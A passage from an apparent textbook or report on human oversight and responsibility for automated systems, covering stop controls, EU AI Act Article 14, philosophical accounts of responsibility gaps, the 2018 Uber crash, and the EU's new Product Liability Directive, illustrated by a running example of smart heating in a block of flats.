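| Robotaxi | The car blocks a lane with a passenger inside | The car parks out of traffic and the passenger can get out or reach a person |
| Drone | It falls | It lands in a clear area or flies back |
| AI agent moving files | Some files are in the old place and some in the new | The agent completes or reverses the current step, then loses its access |

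In the block of flats, the landlord can stop the whole system at the heat pump. That is right for a burst pipe, but if the learning program is faulty, he needs a second control that turns off the program and leaves the heat on. The thermostats should not then keep to their last command, because it may have come from a peak-hour cut.

#### Who can use it

The people closest to a machine often see the danger first but have the least power to stop the machine. Firefighters in San Francisco could call Waymo to have a car moved, but their deputy chief told a hearing that they could not always get through and that the remote staff sometimes could not move the car. The fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, which would keep cars out of an emergency zone without a call. Waymo's representative at the hearing would not commit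 to this.

If anybody could stop anything, a prankster could halt a robotaxi on a bridge or turn off the heating in thirty flats. A good solution is to make the stops that affect the least the easiest to use. Anyone in a flat, including a visitor, could switch its radiators from the learning program to a fixed temperature. A false alarm would then waste only a little energy. Only the landlord could turn off the heat pump, and only the maker could withdraw the program from every building.

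#### Whether it works without the network

On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud supplier, disrupted websites and connected devices for much of the day. Amazon traced the failure to a fault in an automatic system that manages its servers' addresses. Two of the system's programs had interfered with each other and left a database service with an empty address record. The system could not repair the record, so engineers corrected it by hand.

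The affected products included heated and cooled mattress covers made by Eight Sleep. Some owners complained that their beds had become too hot or were stuck upright, and that they could not change this because the app relied on the cloud. Their phones were within arm's reach of the beds throughout the outage but could not control them directly. The company later added an outage mode that lets a phone do this over Bluetooth.

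Local control can also fail if it depends on the same software as everything else. In December 2015 Nest sent its thermostats an update with a bug that went unnoticed for about two weeks. In January the bug drained the batteries in some thermostats, and owners woke up to cold homes. They could not turn up the heat at the wall because the thermostat had no power, and they had to follow a nine-step procedure to restart it. A remote supervisor could not have helped either, because a thermostat without power cannot receive commands.

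Makers can limit such faults by sending an update to a few homes first and waiting before sending it to the rest. The wait has to be long enough for slow faults to appear, and one week would have been too short to reveal the Nest bug. For heating, a mechanical thermostat that turns the radiators on below 16 degrees would protect people even if every computer in the building failed. It is easy to leave out because it costs extra and nobody will notice it in most winters.

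#### Whether everything else stops too

Stopping a machine doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. If the maker shuts down the learning program at seven in the evening, the radiator valves stay where the last command left them. If that command closed them, a person or another program has to open them again.

AI agents make this harder because they can start other programs, schedule jobs for later and pass work to agents run by other companies. A user who closes the window may stop only the agent she was talking to. To stop the rest, the system needs a record of everything the agent has started and a way to cancel each item. The record will be incomplete if another company's agent has passed on part of the job.

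Permission that expires is more dependable than a message telling everything to stop, because access ends even if no message gets through. A helper agent could receive access for ten minutes at a time and lose it unless the first agent or the user renewed it. The energy company's cuts should work the same way. Each command would lower a thermostat's heat for half an hour, and the thermostat would restore it if no further command arrived, so the cloud outage at eight would have ended the cut instead of prolonging it.

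Restarting needs a plan too. Waymo returned its parked cars to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. If thirty cold flats all call for full heat at once, they will exceed what the shared pump can deliver, so the system should begin with the coldest flats or those whose tenants are frail.

### The duty of human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

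- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that select job applicants. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

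Many of the systems described here fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Robotaxis come under EU vehicle-approval law, and the article does not apply to them directly. A safety component in the supply of heating can count as high-risk, but a program that adjusts radiators in one block of flats probably doesn't. A landlord or maker can still use the article as a list of what a supervisor needs, especially since it specifies that a system should stop in a safe state, while many product descriptions mention only an off switch.

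Critics doubt that people can do what such rules expect. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions the policies give them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because having a named overseer is reassuring even if she can't do anything. The experiments on monitoring machines and taking over from them support him. Telling an overseer to stay aware of her tendency to trust a machine does not make her notice its mistakes, and she may be blamed for the ones she misses.

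Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which can fairly be read to mean that an overseer who cannot intervene in time does not satisfy it. No court has yet had to apply this reading. Regulators will also have to decide what counts as evidence of effective oversight. They can easily inspect a job description or a stop button, but it is harder to inspect how long a tired person needs to understand an alarm at night.

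Another reply is that an overseer does not have to catch each error as it happens. She can set limits in advance, suspend a service when conditions change, or withdraw a system after a pattern of mistakes. Waymo's decision to park its fleet took effect over hours, and people can make such decisions well. Faster events need automatic protection that people have designed and tested beforehand. Flemisch and colleagues give the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as an example of trading too fast for humans to manage. During that crash, an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, at a moment no human supervisor could have chosen, and prices then began to recover.

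This reply succeeds only if the organisation admits which dangers its overseer cannot prevent and protects people from those in some other way. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For the block of flats, the landlord and the maker could run a drill on a mild day. They would disconnect the cloud service, have all thirty flats report a fault at once, and time how long it takes to restore heat to the last one. If a frail tenant could not safely wait that long in January, the landlord and the maker need more staff or a thermostat that restores the heat without staff.

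## Deciding whether someone had enough control to be morally responsible

A technician who has to answer thirty heating alarms at once may reach the last flat too late. People may blame her because supervising the heating is her job, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have done in the time she had and what she could have known. These conditions of control and knowledge, introduced earlier, go back to Aristotle, who held that we can praise or blame people only for what they do voluntarily and knowingly.

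Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, point out that ignorance does not excuse a person who took too little care to find out. If the maker's manual doesn't mention that the motion sensor misses people who sit still, the landlord may have an excuse for not knowing it, but he has none if the warning is on page 3 and he never opened the manual.

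According to Porter and colleagues, machine learning weakens both control and knowledge. Engineers have less influence over what a system does, because it can change after they finish with it, and they understand less about how it reaches decisions. They can give a car the ability to overtake, for example, without knowing how it will use that ability on a particular road. Machine learning also makes safety testing less reliable. Regulators normally approve a type of vehicle or aircraft after examining one example, and rely on the factory to make the rest the same. But if 30 identical learning thermostats each adapt to a different household, a test of one no longer shows how the other 29 behave.

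### The responsibility gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. The maker's manual describes how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the maker is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, may lose it in a hole during a sandstorm, and society bears the loss.

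Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases far more common. He imagines lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic patterns and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The argument has five premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over its behaviour.
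2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, in response to surroundings that its designers do not control.
3. It learns partly by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if everyone has done their work properly.
4. People often cannot supervise it closely enough to prevent these mistakes, because it has better information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
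5. The machine cannot take the responsibility itself.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some harmful actions. Matthias leaves the fifth premise mostly unstated, but Sparrow (2007) argues for it directly in *Killer Robots*. He considers whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine could answer for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, and finds none of them satisfactory. Matthias adds that society will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

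The weakest step in the argument is the inference from unavoidable mistakes to a lack of control. A maker can still limit a heating program's mistakes by letting it experiment with changes of half a degree but not five. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. This is a large concession because it means a person can be responsible for putting a machine into use even if she could not predict what it would do later.

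The January evening is not a good example of the gap either, because the sensor had missed people who sat still since the day the landlord installed it, and anyone could have discovered this by sitting still in the room. A better example would be a program that learns, over two winters, that tenants who open a window before eight usually go out soon afterwards, and then starts to lower the heat whenever a window opens. A man with a fever opens his window for air and falls asleep, and his flat goes cold. No engineer wrote that rule, no test covered it, and the landlord could not have read about it anywhere.

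### Control over a risk

One reply is that people who use an unpredictable machine usually know that it is unpredictable. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, argues that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons creates no moral responsibility gap, though it may create a legal one. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that such a weapon could cause a massive loss of life are responsible for using it.

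The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich develops this reply. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. Suppose she sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. She did not control that bombing, because in a similar situation the same order might have led the drone to a different target or to none. But she did control whether people in the region were at risk from the drone. Himmelreich compares her with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

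The commander, unlike the killer, may have meant well. Himmelreich gives the example of the head of a mountain rescue team who knows the danger but sends rangers to help an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. She may have judged the risk well and deserve no blame, but she still has to answer for her decision and perhaps apologise for the result. Much of the responsibility Himmelreich defends is therefore a duty to answer for a decision. Whether the commander is also blameworthy depends on what she knew and how carefully she decided.

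The energy company is in a similar position. Suppose it cuts the heating in 10,000 flats on 40 evenings each winter, and one in every 200,000 cuts to a flat's heating leaves that flat dangerously cold. That is 400,000 cuts a winter, about two of them dangerous. The company can know this without knowing which flats will be affected.

Matthias anticipated this kind of answer and rejected it. He wrote that even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance, errors can still happen, and the figure does not settle who is responsible for them. He and Himmelreich therefore disagree about what a person must foresee to be responsible. The responsibility gap remains if she must foresee the particular harm, but it mostly closes if it is enough that she knowingly exposed people to a risk of that kind. Himmelreich's view is closer to how we treat other risks. For example, we blame a haulier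 who sends out fifty lorries with worn brakes for a crash, even though he could not predict which lorry would crash.

It is easy to have control over a risk, though. A shopkeeper controls whether customers might slip on her floor, because she decides whether to open. Whether she is to blame when one does slip depends on how large the risk was, what precautions she could have taken, who benefited, and whether the people exposed to it had agreed. The tenants never agreed to the energy company's cuts, which counts against the company and the landlord.

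Himmelreich's reply also works only if somebody could have foreseen at least the kind of harm that occurred. The heating system's maker could not have foreseen the rule about open windows, but it could have foreseen that the program would sometimes mistake a habit for a departure. Setting a minimum temperature would have protected the man with the fever. Nobody is to blame for a kind of harm that nobody could have imagined, but that is also true of harm caused by machines that don't learn.

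### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to make sure in advance that somebody will be responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because she may only press a button when a light goes on, influence the parts of the process that matter least, or misunderstand what the machine can do.

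According to a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process that led to it can respond to reasons and is her own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a neighbour collapse in the street, know that she ought to help, and be unable to leave the house. We excuse her because her phobia doesn't respond to a very strong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by applying the same two requirements, which they call tracking and tracing, to people and machines acting together.

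Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Besides getting the right result, the system must be one that would have acted differently if the facts had been different. In one example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and did it very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The heating program has the same fault because it responds to movement, whereas the reason to heat a flat is that somebody is in it.

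Tracing means that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that other people may rightly blame her for those effects. She need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

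The same person has to understand both the machine and her own role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, and together they have all the necessary knowledge, but no one person has all of it. They regard this as a real responsibility gap.

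A system can pass both tests even when its use is wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage, the weapon is under her control and she is fully to blame.

#### The landlord, the energy company and the tenant

Suppose that, before the January evening, the landlord believed the sensor could detect anyone at home and the energy company assumed he had excluded frail tenants from the cuts.

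| Party | Does the heating respond to this party's reasons? | Does someone there understand both the system and their own role? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Partly. It saves energy in empty flats, but it also chills an occupied one, which he does not want | No. He expects tenants to hold him to account, but he overestimates the sensor |
| Energy company | Partly. Demand falls when the company needs it to, but the cut continues however cold a flat gets | No. Its managers know that cuts make flats colder, but they think protecting frail tenants is the landlord's job |
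| Tenant | No. She wants to be warm, and the dial has no effect during a cut | No. She knows that she is cold but not why, and nobody has given her any role beyond turning the dial |

None of these people wanted an old woman to freeze, but the heating system had no way to respond to that, so it fails the tracking test. The result depends on whose reasons we count. If the only relevant reason were the company's wish to reduce demand, the system would pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and regard the choice of relevant reasons as a moral judgement that their definition does not settle. A specification therefore has to list the reasons the system must respond to and state which comes first when they conflict.

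Nobody in the table passes the tracing test. The maker's engineers know about the sensor, but they fail if they regard warning tenants as the landlord's business. Failing the test does not excuse everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people have a duty to check, before relying on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks the cockpit. They also hold that designers have a duty to make such a check possible. The landlord could have asked the maker what the sensor misses, and the maker should have told him without being asked. The tenant had no way to check.

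#### Turning the tests into requirements

A system's use determines how reliably it must track people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a care robot to respond to signs of distress better than a shop robot does. They also point out that designers can change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving automated cars a separate lane if the cars cannot cope with cyclists. The landlord could similarly leave the learning program out of flats where frail people live.

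*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts to make the idea usable by engineers. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini have described three policies for weapons: people can confine a system to fixed limits ("boxed autonomy"), keep every critical decision for themselves ("denied autonomy"), or watch it continuously and intervene ("supervised autonomy"). They also propose rules that link a situation to a human duty. In the flats, such a rule might require a person to confirm that a flat is empty before the program lowers the heat, if it is freezing outside and the tenant is over 75. An inspector can test a rule like this, but it covers only situations that somebody thought of.

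Researchers on automated driving have gone further towards measuring control. They place human reasons on a scale from "proximal", such as a driver's wish to brake now, to "distal", such as society's wish for safe roads. Calvert and colleagues have also developed a score for how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car can exercise over it. Scores make it easier to compare two designs, but somebody still has to judge how well a driver understands the car, and an exact number can make that judgement seem more precise than it was.

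Calvert criticises one framework for weapons because the only human it includes is the operator, although other people can influence the weapon from further away. A specification for the flats would have the same fault if it listed the landlord's switches but left out the maker's updates.

The landlord could try a simple version of both tests before the first winter. To test tracking, he asks a volunteer to sit still in a flat for three hours and checks that the heat stays on, then asks her to leave and checks that it goes down. To test tracing, he, the maker's product manager and the energy company's contract manager each write down, separately, what the sensor can miss and what they would have to answer for if somebody were hurt. If none of the three answers covers both points, the system is not ready for tenants.

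### Responsibility that does not shrink when people share it

The five principles that came out of Keith Miller's talk at the 2010 workshop, which their supporters call "The Rules", address the temptation to hide in a crowd. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, report that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed them. Unlike most codes of ethics, the Rules do not belong to any organisation, and ordinary users can sign them as well as professionals. In paraphrase:

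1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, together with others who do the same or who knowingly use it.
2. A person's responsibility does not get smaller simply because more people become involved.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
4. Everyone involved must make a reasonable effort to consider the people and systems around the artifact.
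5. Nobody who designs, deploys, promotes or evaluates it may deceive users about it or its foreseeable effects.

Under the second rule, a person's blame doesn't shrink simply because others share it, as each share of a bill does when more people split it. If three engineers notice the sensor's fault and each keeps quiet, each has done exactly what a single silent engineer would have done. But an engineer who reports the fault to a competent colleague, and has good reason to believe the colleague will fix it, has done more than one who keeps quiet.

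The Rules are a statement of principle, and the signatures show that people accept them, not that they are right. They also keep the knowledge condition, because they cover only effects a person could reasonably foresee. They therefore address the problem of many hands much better than they address Matthias's responsibility gap.

Luciano Floridi went further in 2016 and gave up that condition. He was concerned with harm caused by many actions together, none of them wrong in itself. The maker's default settings, the landlord's limits and the energy company's cut might each be reasonable, yet together they can leave someone dangerously cold. Floridi proposed that, by default, every agent in the network whose action contributed to the outcome should bear full responsibility for it, whatever they knew or intended. He borrowed the idea partly from strict liability, under which people can be made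 to pay without proof of fault, and partly from the training of neural networks, in which an error at the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. People would have to know about the arrangement in advance, so that they had a reason to watch what the whole network of agents was doing.

This could work well for deciding who must help prevent the next accident, but it is much less convincing as an account of blame. The woman in the chair contributed to the outcome by sitting still, and a neighbour contributed by happening to draw heat from the same pump. Floridi allows exceptions to the default, but the obvious way to decide them is to look at what each person could have known and done, and he set those conditions aside.

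### When the nearest person takes the blame

People sometimes wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases. *Moral Crumple Zones* studies several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a summary of her idea by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business.

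The Uber crash is the case people most often discuss in these terms. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent much of the trip looking down, and investigators concluded she was streaming a television programme on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. To avoid braking for false alarms, they had also made it delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency, and they had switched off Volvo's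 built-in emergency braking. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

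Vasquez deserves some of the blame on both conditions, because she could have braked, knew that watching the road was her job, and chose to have a phone on her lap. But Uber had given her alone a dull monitoring task of the kind that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and disabled a system that might have helped. Several people at the company had more control over those decisions than she did, and plenty of time to think about them. The crumple zone in this case is the difference between her share of the responsibility and her share of the punishment. Prosecutors have to meet a high standard of proof, so their decision not to charge Uber does not show that nobody there was morally responsible.

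In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue that such cases arise because people confuse causing a harm with deserving blame for it. The person in the loop is usually the last human in the chain of causes, so people stop looking when they reach her. Investigators can also overcorrect. The paper cites NHS England guidance that advises people investigating accidents to patients not to use the word "cause", because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues object that nobody can understand an accident without discussing its causes.

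### Measuring how much a person contributed

Detecting a moral crumple zone before an accident would be useful. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose quantifying how much a person contributes to what she and a machine do together. They want to expose cases where someone has a duty to control an outcome but little influence on it. She may lack the authority to act, the system may be too opaque, or her decisions may barely change the odds of the outcome.

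Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. The measure is

human responsibility = *H*(outcome, once we know what the machine did) / *H*(outcome),

where *H* stands for entropy. It is the share of our uncertainty about the outcome that remains after we learn the machine's contribution. If the machine's output settles the outcome, the person scores 0. If it tells us nothing about the outcome, she scores 1.

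Suppose the heating program recommends lowering the heat in half of all cases and keeping it on in the other half, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If she follows both kinds of recommendation equally often, the outcome is evenly balanced and has an entropy of one bit. If she follows the program 90 percent of the time, the uncertainty that remains is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

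so her score is about 0.47.

| How often she follows the program | Her score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The score falls steeply near the end, where supervisors of good machines will usually be. Douer and Meyer conclude that people's contribution is often small even when they have important functions, and that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can therefore mislead. They call their model an initial step. The model assumes that the system's statistical behaviour stays the same over time and that we know how the person and the machine perform. It also leaves out timing, which was decisive in San Francisco and in Tempe.

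The score also doesn't measure whether a supervisor could have prevented a particular harm. A supervisor who could have refused every recommendation but never did scores 0, whether she checked each one carefully and agreed with it or clicked without looking. If a refusal would have kept the woman's heating on that evening, the supervisor had enough control to prevent that harm, even with a score of 0.

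A supervisor who always does the opposite of what the program recommends also scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure, because the program's output still predicts the outcome perfectly. One who ignores the program and tosses a coin scores 1. The measure depends on how well we can predict the outcome from the machine's output, not on the person's power to change the outcome or her understanding of it. Douer and Meyer describe it as a measure of causal responsibility only, so a low score should not count as an excuse.

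Douer and Meyer also discuss an older measure that does capture the power to refuse. It scores a person 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for her action to decide the outcome. If the supervisor's refusal alone would have kept the heat on, *N* is 0 and she scores 1, however often she had agreed before. Douer and Meyer consider this measure of little use for designing systems, because it applies to one known event and leaves out probabilities. But it could still help someone judge a past accident, which is one known event.

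The older measure goes wrong when many people act together. If a board of five votes unanimously to launch a product, two directors would have to change sides before any single vote became decisive, so each director scores 1/3. On a board of nine, each scores 1/5. A director does not become less blameworthy by sitting on a larger board, so these scores cannot be shares of blame.

A company can still use the entropy score as a warning. If a supervisor's score is close to 0, her managers should find out why before they count her as a safeguard. They could plant mistakes, as airports do when they add false weapons to X-ray images, to see how many bad recommendations she refuses.

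### Whether an organisation can be responsible beyond its members

We often blame a company without having any particular employee in mind. Porter and colleagues (2023) accept that institutions can have moral duties and deserve blame, but only because the people in them can choose and understand. They worry that treating a company itself as a moral agent may be inconsistent, since most philosophers deny that status to AI systems for lacking understanding, consciousness or intentions of their own. A company, considered apart from its staff, doesn't obviously have these either, so anyone who counts it as a moral agent needs to explain why an AI system isn't one.

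The philosopher Philip Pettit believes that some groups are responsible in a way that their members are not. He supports this with a puzzle about voting. Suppose the heating system's maker has three directors, who agree that they should launch the product only if the sensor is reliable, the backup is safe and landlords will warn their tenants. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Sensor reliable? | Backup safe? | Landlords will warn tenants? | Should we launch? |
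|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the agreed procedure |

A company can launch a product even though every director thinks it is not ready. If somebody gets hurt, each director can truthfully say they believed this. Pettit concludes that in such cases we should hold the company itself responsible, because otherwise nobody will be held responsible.

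This conclusion is premature when the group is three people in one room. Each director could see what the votes would lead to and could have objected before the launch, so they share responsibility for following the procedure to a result that none of them believed in. Pettit's case is stronger in a large organisation, where no one sees all the answers. The engineers know that the sensor misses people who sit still. The sales staff know that many of the flats house pensioners. The complaints desk has had three calls about heating that went off while somebody was at home. Together they know enough to predict what happens on the January evening, but no single employee does.

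When knowledge of a system is split between departments, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would find a responsibility gap, because their tracing test requires one person who understands both the system and her own role. A critic of Pettit would look for the managers who divided the work and gave the departments no way to compare what they knew. This is often right, since those managers had the power and time to arrange things differently. But they may have left years ago, or followed what everyone then considered good practice.

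In that case the company still exists, and unlike any former manager, it can explain what happened, admit that it had the information, apologise to the woman's family and change how its departments share complaints. It can do this because people inside it can understand the criticism and act on it in the company's name. This is also the best answer to the worry about consistency, since a heating program has nobody inside it to do the same. Blaming the company should not protect a person who did know. If one engineer had seen both the complaints and the test results and kept quiet, she would also be to blame, and the company would be no less so.

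## What makers owe for systems they can still change

Somebody has to pay for the woman's care, whoever deserves blame for the January evening. Under European law, makers are strictly liable for defective products, whether or not anyone was careless. The woman would have to show that the heating system was unsafe and that this harmed her, but not which engineer knew about the sensor.

### The older rule and its date of sale

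European countries have had strict liability for products since a 1985 directive, which Britain put into law through the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives two reasons for strict liability. Makers can absorb losses better than their customers, through insurance or slightly higher prices, and injured people struggle to prove what went wrong.

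The older rule judges a product as it was when the maker put it on the market, so a maker escapes liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. This is fair for a kettle, which the maker never touches again and which may fail later through wear or a bad repair. It is much less fair for a thermostat whose software the maker can change overnight. The Nest update that left homes cold in January 2016 went to thermostats that had worked when people bought them, and a maker in that position can argue that it sold a sound product.

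A claim based on the update alone is also difficult. Under the British Act, a company that supplies software with hardware is liable for the resulting product, but a company that supplies only software is not (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). An update sent over the internet comes without hardware. A claimant could therefore lose on both the thermostat, which was sound when sold, and the update, which was not a product.

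### Software, services and the maker's control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, closes both gaps. It counts software as a product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this applies however the customer receives the software, including as a cloud service. Free software developed outside any business is exempt, but a maker that builds it into a commercial product may be liable for it. An injured tenant can still claim from the heating system's maker even if the presence detection contains free code written by strangers.

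A "related service" is a digital service that a product needs for at least one of its functions. The remote service that runs the learning program fits this definition, because the thermostat cannot learn without it. The Directive treats related services as components, like a valve or a motor. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's manufacturer and the product's maker can both be liable, provided that the product's maker supplied the component or agreed to its connection.

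However, the outage at eight o'clock is not necessarily a defect in the cloud service, since every remote service fails sometimes. The tenant can argue more simply that a thermostat is defective if it cannot restore the heat without a remote service.

Much of the Directive depends on the phrase "manufacturer's control", which Article 4(5) defines. A maker has control when it supplies a component, an update or a modification, or when it authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company, even if it has not sent one for years.

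It is less clear whether the energy company's peak-hour service is a component of the thermostat. The maker agreed to the connection that lets the company turn down the heat, but the thermostat can heat a flat without the service. The answer may depend on whether a court regards taking part in peak-hour cuts as one of the thermostat's functions.

### How a court decides that a product is defective

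Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including several that the article lists and that matter especially for networked systems.

| What the court considers | In the block of flats |
|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Tenants sit still for hours |
| Any ability to go on learning after the sale | The program may start lowering the heat whenever a window opens |
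| Foreseeable effects of connected products | A peak-hour command can lower the heat and fail to restore it |
| Needs of the people for whom the maker intends it | Some tenants are old or ill |
| Safety rules, including those on cybersecurity | An intruder should not be able to shut the valves |
| When the product left the maker's control | It has not, as long as the maker can update it |

The entry on learning answers part of a criticism by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). She argues that products with AI components "behave", while the traditional test for a defect checks for a fixed condition. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but not for products. Article 7 requires courts to take learning into account but does not specify which learned behaviour is unacceptable.

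A claimant can often avoid that difficulty. The man with the fever, whose flat went cold because the heating program had learned to lower the heat when a window opened, could argue that a program with no minimum temperature was unsafe from the start, whatever it learned later. He would not then have to prove that the learned rule was a defect.

Even if the product is defective, the maker can still defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) takes this defence away if the defect is due to one of the following and the cause is within the maker's control:

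- a related service;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

A maker can still rely on the defence if a plumber bent the valve in the third year, but not if the valve stays shut because of last night's update.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the defence does not help a maker whose staff overlooked something that other engineers could have found. The relevant period can extend beyond the sale, for as long as the product remains within the maker's control. Member states may keep existing laws that deny makers this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific kinds of product.

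### When somebody else becomes the maker

Suppose the landlord pays a contractor to replace the thermostats' software, without the maker's agreement, so that they can take commands from a cheaper energy company. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer.

National or EU safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. If they set no threshold, a modification must meet two conditions to count as substantial. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Software that drops the lower temperature limit might well meet both conditions, while new colours on the display would meet neither.

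The contractor, and perhaps the landlord, would then have to answer for the altered system as if they had made it. They could escape liability for a defect, such as a cracked valve, in a part the modification did not affect. A tenant who experiments with her own thermostat does not become a manufacturer, because she is not supplying it to anyone or using it for business.

### Who can claim, for what and for how long

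Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation under the Directive. They need not have bought the product, so a tenant's guest has the same claim as the tenant. An insurer that has paid the hospital can take over the injured person's claim.

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data not used professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and things used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss. If a pipe freezes and bursts, the tenant can claim for her ruined carpet, but a company that owns the building has to rely on its contract with the maker or on other law.

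A person has three years to start a claim after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim also normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. A heat pump and its controls can easily stay in use for more than ten years, so a tenant harmed in the eleventh winter may be too late to claim, even if the maker sent an ordinary update the night before.

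The start date caused a similar problem. The Directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older directive would continue to cover only those placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered products first placed on the market on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date to 8 December.

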